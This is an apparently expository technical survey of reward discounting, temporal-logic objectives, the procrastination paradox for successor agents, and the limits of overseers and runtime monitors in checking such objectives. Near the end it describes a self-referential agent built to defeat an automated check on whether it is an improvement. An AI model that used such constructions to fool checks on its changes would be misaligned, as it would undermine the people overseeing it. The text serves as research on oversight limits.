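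With a deadline of N steps, the agent takes the 100-step slow route if N is at least 100 and the quick one otherwise. Whatever N is, the agent will take the quick route if the slow one needs N + 1 steps. The agent's choice also depends on how many steps it has already used. If N is 150 and it has used 60, too few remain for the slow route, so it takes the risky quick one. After step 150 it has no reason to pursue the goal. The discounted agent's choice doesn't depend on when it reaches the two routes.

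For "the lamp never fails", the loss can be worse. The matching substitute scores 1 − γᵀ if the lamp first fails at step T, and 1 if it never fails. Suppose lamp A fails at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise never fails, while lamp B always fails at step 10,000. With γ = 0.999, the expected score is about 0.9 for lamp A and about 0.99995 for lamp B, so the agent picks lamp B even though it is certain to fail.

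A discount is safe if we know how long success takes. Suppose some best policy takes M steps on average to reach the goal, counting runs that never reach it as 0. Since 1 − γᵀ is at most (1 − γ)T, discounting lowers this policy's value by at most (1 − γ)M. The discounted agent chooses a policy whose discounted value is at least as high, and removing the discount can only raise that value. The agent therefore loses at most (1 − γ)M in undiscounted value, which is 0.05 when M = 100 and γ = 0.9995. By the same reasoning, an agent with a deadline at step N loses at most the probability that the best policy succeeds only after step N.

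### Cleverer rewards

Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward can work, even one that depends on the whole history, if the designer must fix the rewards and the discount factor γ without knowing the transition probabilities. They assume the designer knows the states, the actions and which state is the goal.

In the paper's example, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a trap. Action 2 leads to a waiting room, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability q at each step. If p = 1 and q = 0, action 1 always succeeds and action 2 never does, so the reward scheme must give a higher reward for going straight to the goal than for waiting forever. Call the difference d. Because of the discount, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards add up to less than d/2. If q is instead positive but so small that the agent almost certainly waits longer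 than t steps, action 2 is certain to succeed eventually, but its expected reward rises by at most a little more than d/2. If p is also slightly below 1, action 1 still has the higher expected reward, although it sometimes fails.

With the plain reward γᵀ, if p = 0.9 and q is one in a million, the agent chooses action 2 only if the discount γ exceeds about 0.99999989. This environment has just four states, so a moderate discount can be unsafe even in a small environment.

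The proof uses the discount only to obtain a horizon. Every computable objective has a horizon, so the same argument shows that no computable objective can guarantee that, for every choice of transition probabilities, its best policies maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

This result does not apply to long-run average rewards, which Le and colleagues used, because they have no horizon. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, its expected average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal.

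Alur and colleagues also let the designer alter the environment, as long as the learner can still simulate the altered version one step at a time without knowing the probabilities. They proved that no such alteration turns "the lamp never fails" into a discounted problem whose nearly best policies are always nearly best for the lamp objective. This is again because the lamp objective isn't robust, while discounted rewards are. They left open whether the designer could succeed if each simulated step could use an unlimited number of real steps.

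### Substitutes for temporal logic

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives each temporal operator a random deadline. At every step, "eventually" expires with probability μ. An agent that reaches the goal at step T meets the deadline with probability (1 − μ)ᵀ⁻¹, which is the discounted substitute with γ = 1 − μ, up to a constant factor. "Always" succeeds if the condition holds until the operator expires.

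"Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL" aims for specifications that don't need retuning for each environment. In its example, the agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state. Action 1 passes through a bad state once on the way to the goal. Action 2 leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state, so only action 2 can succeed. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. If p = 0.1, the agent chooses action 2 for any r above 0.16. If p = 0.3, no penalty is large enough to make it choose action 2, because an agent that gets stuck is penalized at every step. The paper's logic instead tracks whether the agent has already touched a bad state and counts the failure only once per run, so action 2 is the better choice for every p below 1.

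This removes one way in which a reward depends on the environment, but the choice of μ still depends on it, as the two routes show. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that their policies tend to favor satisfying a formula quickly.

Objectives such as "pressed infinitely often" need a different construction, because no single event completes them. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, translate the objective into an automaton with marked transitions, where a run succeeds if it makes marked transitions infinitely often. At each marked transition, the agent moves with probability 1 − ζ to an extra state, which is the only state that gives a reward. A run with k marked transitions reaches that state with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1.

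This scheme has no discount for waiting, so the score 1 − ζᵏ isn't computable and, like the button objective, can only be approximated from below.

The score overvalues runs that press many times and then stop. Suppose one policy presses 50 times and then stops, while another presses forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never presses. With ζ = 0.9, the first scores 0.995 and the second 0.9, so the agent chooses a policy that always fails. It chooses correctly once ζ exceeds about 0.955.

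Hahn and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in every finite environment. The overestimate for a policy is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of marked transitions before the run settles into a group of states it never leaves. ζ is high enough if, for every policy that looks only at the current state, (1 − ζ)f is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. Both f and the gap depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If some policy is certain to meet the objective, any ζ works in theory, because a policy that reaches the extra state with probability 1 has no chance of settling where no marked transitions occur.

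Learning can still need a high ζ in that case. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state environment in which one choice leads through many marked transitions to a dead end and the other leads to success. With ζ near 0, their learner rated the two choices equally and mixed them, which gave a success rate of 0.5. The success rate jumped to 1 as ζ grew, but the learner's estimate for the bad choice fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

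They also found a fault that no discount can fix in an earlier scheme by Sadigh and colleagues, which used a separate reward function for each way of meeting an objective. Suppose the agent must eventually stay forever in square A or square B, and its first move takes it to either with probability 1/2. An agent that stays where it lands is certain to succeed. But an agent rewarded only for staying in A will leave B and try again, at the risk of falling into a trap, and it reaches A with probability only 2/3.

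*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. In a marked state the agent receives 1 − γ_B, and everything later is multiplied by γ_B. In any other state it receives nothing, and the multiplier is γ. A run that stays in marked states forever therefore scores exactly 1. As both factors tend to 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of every policy that looks only at the current state tends to its probability of meeting the objective. There are finitely many such policies, so from some γ onwards the best policy for the rewards is also best for the objective. The proof doesn't show how to calculate that γ without knowing the environment.

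Their experiments used γ = 0.99999 and γ_B = 0.99. In one, a robot on a grid had to reach a safe square and stay there. The shortest route had a 0.2 chance of hitting an unsafe square, and the learned policy took a longer route that avoided the danger. At this γ, 100 extra steps lowered the score by only 0.1%. But the same settings would fail if marked states were rare. A policy that visits one every 1,000 steps forever scores about 0.50, measured from a visit, so the agent would prefer a 60% chance of visiting one at every step forever.

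*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) replaces Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors with one, which applies only when the agent earns a reward. The rewards for the first k marked transitions are 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, which add up to (1 − ζᵏ)/(1 − ζ). This sum is Hahn and colleagues' score multiplied by a constant.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every discount factor γ from some point up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarises the proof. The proof only needs to consider policies that take a fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many of these. The discounted values of such a policy solve a system of linear equations, so each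 value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many γ. Above the largest of these γ below 1, across all pairs of policies, the ranking of the policies never changes.

In the two-route example, the routes' values cross at only one discount factor between 0 and 1, about 0.9989. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the general case, in which the discount factors divide into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy.

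If reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 once, a policy's discounted value tends to its probability of success as γ tends to 1, so Blackwell-optimal policies maximise that probability. Among policies that are equally likely to succeed, the Blackwell-optimal ones are the fastest on average, because for γ close to 1 the discounted value is roughly the probability of success minus (1 − γ) times the average time taken. A Blackwell-optimal agent with the button objective therefore presses immediately.

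To use this result we need a γ beyond the last crossing. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a point above which every discounted-best policy is Blackwell-optimal. They calculate an upper bound on it when all rewards and transition probabilities are known fractions. The bound exists because the crossings and 1 are roots of polynomials, and two different roots of a polynomial are separated by a minimum distance that depends on its degree and coefficients. The bound requires no assumption about how the states connect, but an agent that is still learning its transition probabilities can't calculate it.

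*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) also covers two-player games. If we fix one player's strategy, the other faces an ordinary decision process. The paper proves that a discount close enough to 1 for every decision process obtained this way is also close enough for the game.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a single discount γ works for any finite collection of reasoning tasks of limited length, as long as γ is above the largest of their thresholds. This fails for an infinite collection whose thresholds approach 1, such as the two-route problems with slow routes of every length.

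Discounting can also fail in a single environment with infinitely many states. In the rising-button example, a discount factor of γ has the same effect as ending the process with probability 1 − γ at each step. The best step at which to press the button therefore keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

### Approximation or replacement

Littman and colleagues favour replacing the original objective. They call ordinary temporal logic "too unforgiving" for learning, whereas Yang and colleagues proved that the proposed substitute is PAC-learnable. A preference for speed may also match the designer's wishes better than the original objective did, since few people are indifferent between success tomorrow and success in a million years.

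A discount fixes how much risk of failure the agent will accept to finish sooner, and few designers would agree to that tradeoff if they saw it written out. With γ = 0.999, the agent will accept a 10% risk of failure to save 106 steps, and a 99% risk to save 4,603. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications γ is an artificial parameter, used to make the algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. In those cases, its value isn't evidence of anyone's preference.

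A real danger of running out of time doesn't justify a discount either, because that danger belongs in the model of the environment. If there is a 0.1% chance at each step that everything ends, an agent with the original objective already prefers faster routes to the right degree. Adding a discount of 0.999 counts the danger twice, and the agent behaves as if the chance were about 0.2%.

Designers can ask for speed without giving up success. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) does this by ranking the temporal objective above an average reward. It addresses tasks that continue without resets and cites several limitations of discounting in that setting.

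Replacing the original objective with a discount or a deadline makes sense when the deadline is real, as with a document that is useless after Friday, or when the designer accepts the discount's trade-off between speed and the chance of success. Using either as an approximation makes sense when the designer can bound how long a good policy takes. Without such a bound, a guarantee for the substitute may imply little about the original. For example, if γ = 0.999 and the route that is certain to succeed takes 107 steps, an agent can get the best possible discounted score by taking a faster route that fails one time in ten.

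## Can an agent that trusts its later self put the task off for ever?

An agent with the button objective can score 1 by pressing the button immediately. But if it expects its later self to press, and that later self reasons the same way at every step, it never presses the button and scores 0. This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky (2013) described in a short technical note of the same name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wanted to know when an AI can trust the successors it builds.

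### Why every version waits

We can treat the agent at each step as a separate agent, so that agent 2 is what agent 1 becomes or builds one step later. Each agent has a theory, a set of axioms from which it proves statements. Each agent waits if its theory proves that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses. This rule looks safe because an agent loses nothing by waiting if the proof is right.

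Suppose also that each agent trusts the next one's theory, so it can prove that whatever the next theory proves is true. Agent 1 can then reason as follows:

1. Agent 2 follows the rule, so either it presses or its theory proves that some agent after it will press.
2. If agent 2's theory proves this, then it is true.
3. In both cases, some agent after agent 1 presses.

Agent 1 has proved that a later agent will press, so it waits. The same argument works for every later agent, so they all wait and none of them ever presses.

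The reasoning would be correct if there were only five agents. Agent 5 has no successor, so a sound theory can't prove that a later agent will press the button, and agent 5 presses it. Agents 1 to 4 were therefore right to wait. The endless version has no base case, because each agent's proof relies on what the next agent does or proves, and no agent presses for a reason of its own.

### What the agents' theories must be like

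Löb's theorem rules out the simpler design of giving all the agents the same theory. It applies to any theory T that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. If T proved the quoted sentence for every φ, including 0 = 1, it would therefore prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The wiki entry *tiling agents* calls the resulting lack of trust between agents with the same axioms the Löbian obstacle.

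An endless sequence of different theories T₁, T₂, T₃, ... can get around this, where each theory proves only that the next one is sound. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed such a sequence, and its theories are consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is.

But every sequence of this kind has a flaw. Yudkowsky's note presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that if each theory extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models.

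A model of a theory is a structure in which the theory's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of Peano arithmetic, while a nonstandard model also contains elements larger than every ordinary number. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives a short proof that such models exist. We add a symbol x to the axioms and require that x ≠ 0, x ≠ 1, x ≠ 2 and so on. Any finite number of these requirements can hold in the ordinary numbers, because x can be a number they don't rule out. By the compactness theorem of logic, some model of the axioms satisfies all the requirements, and in that model x isn't an ordinary number.

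The button story contains most of the proof of the theorem. T₁ proves that some agent after agent 1 presses. This is false of the ordinary steps, because every agent waits, so the ordinary numbers aren't a model of T₁. In any model of T₁, the press comes at a nonstandard step, after every step that an agent actually reaches. The same is true of every other theory in the sequence. (The proof requires one arithmetic formula that describes the whole sequence. If a program can generate the theories, such a formula exists.)

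These theories can be free of contradictions and still prove something false. The sequence was attractive because it let every agent trust the next one without end, but the theorem shows that agents with this trust always reach some false conclusions, of which the button is a simple example.

### Trusting a successor to be consistent

A weaker kind of trust is enough for some goals. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) defines Tₙ as Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A program can check whether any given n encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

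Peano arithmetic can't prove that the check succeeds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. These theories can't rule out that the chain ends somewhere. If some n encoded a contradiction, Tₙ would be equivalent to plain Peano arithmetic, and the theories before it would add only finitely many consistency statements. Fallenstein uses this to prove that all the theories are sound if ZFC is consistent.

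If a program can simulate the lamp, consistency is enough to ensure that agent 2's theory proves the objective "the lamp never fails" only if it is true. Suppose the theory proves that the lamp never fails, but the lamp fails at step 500. The theory can also prove the failure from a simulation of the first 500 steps, so it contains a contradiction. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world".

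Trust in consistency doesn't work for the button. If nobody ever presses it, no finite simulation can show this, so a consistent theory may still prove that somebody will. An endless chain of agents can therefore use trust in consistency to pass on the goal of preserving something, but not the goal of doing something once.

### The same failure with probabilities

The paradox can also arise without formal proofs. Suppose the agents consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult it. Let aₙ be the probability that agent n presses, and let bₙ be the probability the oracle gives to a press by agent n or a later agent. These must satisfy

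bₙ = aₙ + (1 − aₙ)bₙ₊₁.

Agent n must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1, and may do either if bₙ₊₁ is 1.

Every bₙ must then be 1. If some bₙ were below 1, bₙ₊₁ would be too, because the equation makes bₙ at least as large as bₙ₊₁. Agent n would then have to press, which would make bₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. But once every bₙ is 1, the equations hold whatever the agents do. All of them can wait, and the oracle then gives probability 1 to a press that never happens.

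This proves only that endless waiting is possible, since the equations also hold if every agent presses. When all the agents wait, the equation reduces to bₙ = bₙ₊₁, which is true of any constant. A program that searched for the first press would never return an answer, so the oracle has to assign the missing probability to "yes" or "no", and the equation allows "yes".

### Logical induction and endless delay

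In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski asks what happens if the agent forms its beliefs by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats the probabilities as prices in a market for bets. A program updates the prices every day as it proves more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

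In the original button example, Demski points out that the agent presses as long as it has any doubt about its later self, because pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth less. But he argues that if delay has a real benefit, the agent could procrastinate forever, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions such as whether a program halts.

Suppose pressing a button after a bell rings scores 1, pressing it before the bell rings scores 0.5, and never pressing it scores 0. The bell rings when a certain program halts. The program never halts, but the agent's axioms can't prove this, and the agent's probability that it will halt settles at 0.6. If the agent trusts itself to press when the bell rings, waiting seems to be worth about 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 for pressing now, so the agent waits forever and scores 0.

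The agent's belief that it will eventually press the button is false but coherent. Demski compares it to believing in nonstandard numbers. The axioms do not rule out that the program halts, but in any model where it does, it halts at a nonstandard step.

However, an agent that never presses can't keep believing that it will press *soon*. *Logical Induction* includes a theorem about learning not to anticipate halting. For any efficiently generated sequence of programs that never halt, and any computable function f, the probability that the method gives on day n to the nth program halting within f(n) steps approaches 0. This applies to programs that simulate the agent and stop at its first press after day n, so the probability of a press within the next 1,000 steps, or even 2ⁿ steps, approaches 0. The agent can remain confident only about a press with no computable deadline.

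*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) applies the same theorem to trust. An agent with consistent axioms learns to trust that they will produce no contradiction within any period specified in advance, however long.

The agent will keep delaying only if the benefit of delay also outweighs its remaining doubt that it will press later. Logical induction never leads to certainty, even in the limit, about a statement that the axioms don't prove. So if the agent never presses, its probability of a later press settles below 1, say at 0.95. Under the rising button objective, pressing is worth more than 0.95 from step 21 onwards, so the agent presses once its probability has settled.

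### Can a better rule for beliefs prevent this?

One might require the probability of a press by step n to approach the probability of an eventual press as n grows. Probability measures on infinite histories always have this property. For probabilities of mathematical statements, it is an extra requirement, called Gaifman's condition. It would prevent the agent from giving probability 0.6 to an eventual press while giving probability 0 to a press by step n for every n.

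 Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how much this requires. Suppose a probability function gives 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, adds probabilities correctly for statements that exclude each other, and satisfies Gaifman's condition. Then it gives 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. (The paper's statement of the theorem misprints the sum as a product.)

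The proof adds one quantifier at a time. If "some x has property ψ" is true, one of its instances is true and already has probability 1, so the statement does too. If it is false, every instance already has probability 0, so Gaifman's condition gives the statement probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define a function that gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so no program can compute it with any fixed number of nested limits.

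Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction or procrastination, but their result sharpens Demski's point. A better method couldn't supply the missing guarantee. They show that without Gaifman's condition, the probabilities can be limit-computable but can't be approximable from below or from above. The probabilities that logical induction settles on are limit-computable in this way.

Limit-computable probabilities can't satisfy Gaifman's condition even for just the statements like "somebody presses at some step", where a program can check each step. These may be the only statements for which the agent needs the condition. To satisfy it, the probabilities would have to be right about every halting question. A program with a halting oracle could then use them to extend Peano arithmetic, together with all the true answers to halting questions, to a complete and consistent theory. Gödel's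 incompleteness argument, repeated for programs with a halting oracle, rules this out. An agent with beliefs about fewer statements can avoid the problem, as in Demski's example with the probabilities 1/2ᵗ⁺¹.

### Ending the chain of trust

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let theory 0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each theory k + 1 add to theory k the assumption that theory k is sound. An agent with theory 10 can trust a successor with theory 9, and so on down to theory 0. If the agent with theory 0 is the last one, it has no successor to rely on, so it presses unless an earlier agent already has. All these theories are sound, so an agent that waits is right to expect a later agent to press.

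The countdown can use any well-founded order, meaning one with no endless descending sequence. For example, the first agent can let its successor choose the starting number. The successor has to choose a finite number, so the countdown ends however large that number is.

The drawback is that each successor can prove less than the agent before it, and the trust eventually ends. This is acceptable for pressing a button once, but not for maintaining a lamp forever. Fallenstein's chain suits the lamp better because it never ends. From some point on, all its theories also have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

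### Making late presses count for less

A continuous objective solves the problem in the oracle version. Suppose a press k steps from now scores 0.9ᵏ, and let vₙ be the value the oracle reports at step n. If nobody presses, vₙ = 0.9vₙ₊₁. Since every value is between 0 and 1, v₁ is at most 0.9ᵏ for every k, so it must be 0, and the oracle can no longer report a positive value for a press that never happens.

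A fixed horizon also helps the other versions. The agent then needs to trust only claims such as "a later agent presses by step 100", which a program can check, so Fallenstein's sound theories are enough. In the bell example, logical induction would stop giving much probability to a press within the horizon, and the agent would press before the bell.

But the agent no longer has the original objective, and a discount can make it accept a higher risk of failure to finish sooner.

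### Successors that act at random

The agents' trust in their later selves can be correct if they choose actions randomly. Suppose each agent chooses an action of value v with probability proportional to e^(αv), where α is positive, so better actions are more likely. Under the button objective, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1, so each agent presses with probability at least 1/2. The chance that ten agents in a row all wait is at most 1/1,024, and the chance that every agent waits is 0, so the oracle is correct when it gives probability 1 to an eventual press.

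This works only if the chance of pressing doesn't shrink too fast. If agent 1 presses by accident with probability 1/4 and each successor is half as likely to do so as the agent before it, the probability that the button is never pressed is about 0.58. A series of agents that keep making themselves more reliable could have this problem.

Randomness is also a problem for objectives that require something to last. If each successor has a fixed chance of putting out the lamp by accident, the lamp is certain to go out eventually.

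Doubt about whether a particular successor will press the button does not by itself give the agent a reason to press now. If each successor tries to press but fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, one of them will eventually succeed, so waiting does not lower the agent's expected score under the button objective. But if the next handover has a 1% chance of permanently ending the chain, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses now.

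### Trust based on expected scores

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises its expected score has no reason to modify itself. It builds on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper's most developed result, the agent must know the rule that produces its later choices, but it doesn't need to predict the choices themselves. The agent must also estimate how good a later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

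Each self-modification in this result changes only one response and can't force another self-modification. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn how good an endless chain of modifications is, because it won't have observed all the consequences at any finite time. Their results also don't ensure that the agent presses the button, since it can wait forever without modifying itself.

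### When self-trust isn't the problem

The button objective has a best policy, and an agent that could perfectly predict what it would do under each policy could find one. The same is true in the bell example, where the best policy is to press immediately. These agents fail because they predict the future incorrectly.

Perfect prediction doesn't help with the rising button, because for every policy there is a better one. A countdown doesn't help either. Starting from a higher number always gives a higher score, so choosing where to start the countdown is the same problem as choosing when to press.

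## How can an overseer check an objective that no finite history settles?

An overseer who watches an agent with the button objective can confirm success but never failure. If the agent presses the button at step 40, the first 40 steps of the log prove that the score is 1, but no number of steps without a press proves that it is 0. An overseer who followed a rule such as "dismiss the agent after a million steps without a press" would also dismiss an agent that was about to press.

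For every objective approximable from below, a finite history can prove a lower bound on the score, but in general it can't rule out a higher one. With the lamp, the overseer can prove failure but never success.

### Verifiable, refutable, decidable in the limit

Kelly's work belongs to formal learning theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes as a theory of how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions. *tol the topological connection*, a set of notes from one of his courses, defines a hypothesis as verifiable if, whenever it is true, the observer will eventually have information that rules out its being false. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets of histories, so "pressed at some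 time" is verifiable and "the lamp never fails" is refutable.

We can weaken the terms "verifiable", "refutable" and "decidable" by letting the observer change its answer. A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit if some method of answering yes or no after each observation settles on yes exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the answers may keep changing forever. "Pressed only finitely often" is verifiable in the limit, because the observer can answer no at each press and yes otherwise. Its negation, "pressed infinitely often", is refutable in the limit. A hypothesis is decidable in the limit if one method always settles on the right answer.

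According to *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017), a hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of locally closed sets, where a locally closed set is the intersection of an open set and a closed set. The hypothesis "pressed exactly once" is locally closed. According to *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016), a hypothesis is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its negation are countable unions of locally closed sets.

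An overseer may be willing to reverse its verdict only a few times. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) calls this limit the observer's switching tolerance, and distinguishes methods that start from "yes" from those that start from "no". For the button, an overseer who starts from "no" changes its answer at most once, when it sees a press. One who starts from "yes" must eventually switch to "no" if no press comes, and back to "yes" if one comes later. So an overseer that tolerates only one reversal has to start from "no" for the button and from "yes" for the lamp.

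These definitions concern a single history. An overseer who can run the agent many times may instead want to know how likely a policy is to succeed. Genin and Kelly point out that random samples are usually logically compatible with every statistical hypothesis, so they extend the theory to statistical evidence. In the button example, the overseer can see only whether the agent pressed the button before each run ended. Many runs of 1,000 steps give a good estimate of the probability that the agent presses it by step 1,000, but that is only a lower bound on the policy's value.

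### What a monitor can report

In runtime verification, engineers attach to a running system a program called a monitor that reports whether the run meets a requirement. A finite history is a good prefix if every continuation meets the requirement, and a bad prefix if none does. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) explains that an impartial monitor must output "?" while both outcomes remain possible.

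*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls a finite history ugly if no continuation of it is a good or a bad prefix. A requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The definition in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) is equivalent for single runs. It requires that every observation can be extended to one that settles whether the requirement is met.

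The button objective is monitorable because one press settles it after any finite history. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that all safety and guarantee requirements are monitorable. For a safety requirement, if every continuation of a finite history meets the requirement, that history is already a good prefix. Otherwise some continuation violates the requirement, and because it is a safety requirement, a finite part of that continuation proves the violation. Combinations are monitorable too, since we can extend a history until one requirement is settled, then extend it again until the other is.

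*Monitoring Data Minimisation* gives "every request is acknowledged" as its example of a non-monitorable requirement. After any finite history, the system could still acknowledge every outstanding and future request, or it could ignore the next one forever, so the history can neither prove nor refute the requirement. If each request must be acknowledged within 50 steps, a single missed deadline refutes the requirement.

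A requirement can also stop being monitorable during a run. For example, a press at step 2 satisfies the requirement "pressed at step 2, or pressed infinitely often", but if the agent doesn't press at step 2, no later finite history can settle whether the requirement is met.

Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, so if the agent never presses the button, the monitor outputs "?" forever. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that published definitions disagree about which requirements are monitorable, and it distinguishes stronger versions of monitorability by whether the monitor detects all successes, all failures or both. The table applies these distinctions to the earlier examples.

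| Requirement | In Kelly's terms | Monitorable | What a monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed by step 100 | Decidable | Yes | Every success and every failure |
| Pressed at some time | Verifiable | Yes | Every success |
| The lamp never fails | Refutable | Yes | Every failure |
| Pressed exactly once | Decidable in the limit | Yes | Only failures with two or more presses |
| Pressed infinitely often | Refutable in the limit | No | Nothing |

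### Why there is no general stopping rule

Lu proves that even an overseer who has the agent's source code has no general method for working out when the agent's verdict is final. The result concerns programs g that give a guess g(x, t), either 0 or 1, for every input x and stage t, and whose guesses for each x eventually stop changing. No single program can, for every such g and x, return a stage after which the guess for x never changes.

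No method can compute, for every program, a stage after which the guess about whether it halts never changes. Let the guess g(e, t) be 1 if program e halts within t steps and 0 otherwise, so that the guess for each program changes at most once. Suppose some method returned such a stage m for every e. We could then run e for m steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

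Finding a stage at which the guess is correct, even if it might change later, would be just as hard. If a program could always find such a stage, we could read off the guess there, so the limit would be computable.

A rule such as "stop once the guesses have been stable for a while" can still work well for a limited class of problems. Lu tested several stopping rules on learners that had to discover a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher. The inputs were 8, 12 or 16 bits long, and each hidden rule was the parity of some of those bits, meaning whether an odd number of them were 1s. The learner had to decide when it could do without the teacher, aiming for an error rate of at most 2%. When 10% of the inputs came from the full range and the rest from a smaller set of frequent inputs, stopping on stable predictions left the error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials.

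A learner that knew it was looking for a parity rule, and could choose its questions, was certain of the rule when it stopped in every trial. In Lu's three-bit example, the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1 for the inputs 110, 101 and 011. These answers fit both "the parity of the first two bits" and "the third bit". The third answer added no information, because under any parity rule it follows from the other two. Asking about 100 instead would have identified the rule.

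This stopping rule depends on knowing which features of the input the hidden rule can use, and how those features can vary. Lu proves that no program can always determine the range of variation from the code that computes the features, even when there is only one. For example, the feature might be 0 on every input until some program halts and 1 after that.

### When an interactive agent's score is computable

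*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a program can calculate an interactive agent's exact expected score. The agent has finitely many actions and observations and acts for a fixed number of steps. It has limited computing time at each step and takes a default action if it runs out. The probabilities of observations and the final rewards must be computable fractions.

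The fixed number of steps limits the length of each history, and the finite set of observations limits how many histories there are. With two possible observations and 20 steps, for example, a deterministic agent can produce at most 1,048,576 histories. The time limit means we can always find out what the agent does next. Using fractions lets us compare two agents' scores exactly. With arbitrary computable numbers, we could still approximate each score, but could not always tell whether one agent was strictly better. Moser and colleagues suggest accepting a new agent only if the approximations prove an improvement of at least a fixed margin.

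If we remove the time limits, an automatic check of whether a new agent is better can fail. Suppose the check always finishes and accepts a new agent exactly when it is an improvement. An agent scores 1 if its program eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. A new agent can run the check on itself, then output 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check is then wrong either way, because the agent scores 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. A check that uses random coin tosses can fail too, even if it is allowed to err a third of the time, because a program could calculate the exact probability that the check accepts.

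A check can still be reliable if it is allowed to miss improvements. For example, it can accept a new agent only with a proof that the agent is better than the current one. Moser and colleagues show that any such check misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving an improvement requires proving that the current agent never succeeds, and no finite run is enough to prove that.

### Belief in place of proof

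An overseer that cannot prove what the true score is can still form a degree of belief about it, by starting with a probability distribution over infinite histories and updating by Bayes' rule. Lévy's zero-one law implies that the expected score given the history so far converges to the true score with probability 1, for every bounded objective that has an expected score.

For a yes-or-no objective, the proof starts with a forecast that uses only the first n steps and is wrong with probability at most ε². Such a forecast exists if n is large enough. From step n onwards, the overseer's belief differs from the forecast by at most the current probability that the forecast is wrong. This probability changes like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, so the chance that it ever exceeds ε is at most ε²/ε = ε. Except on a set of histories with small probability, the forecast is right and the belief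 stays within ε of the truth from step n onwards.

The law applies even to "pressed infinitely often", for which no program converges to the right score on every history. This is possible because the law allows exceptions, as long as the overseer assigns them a total probability of 0.

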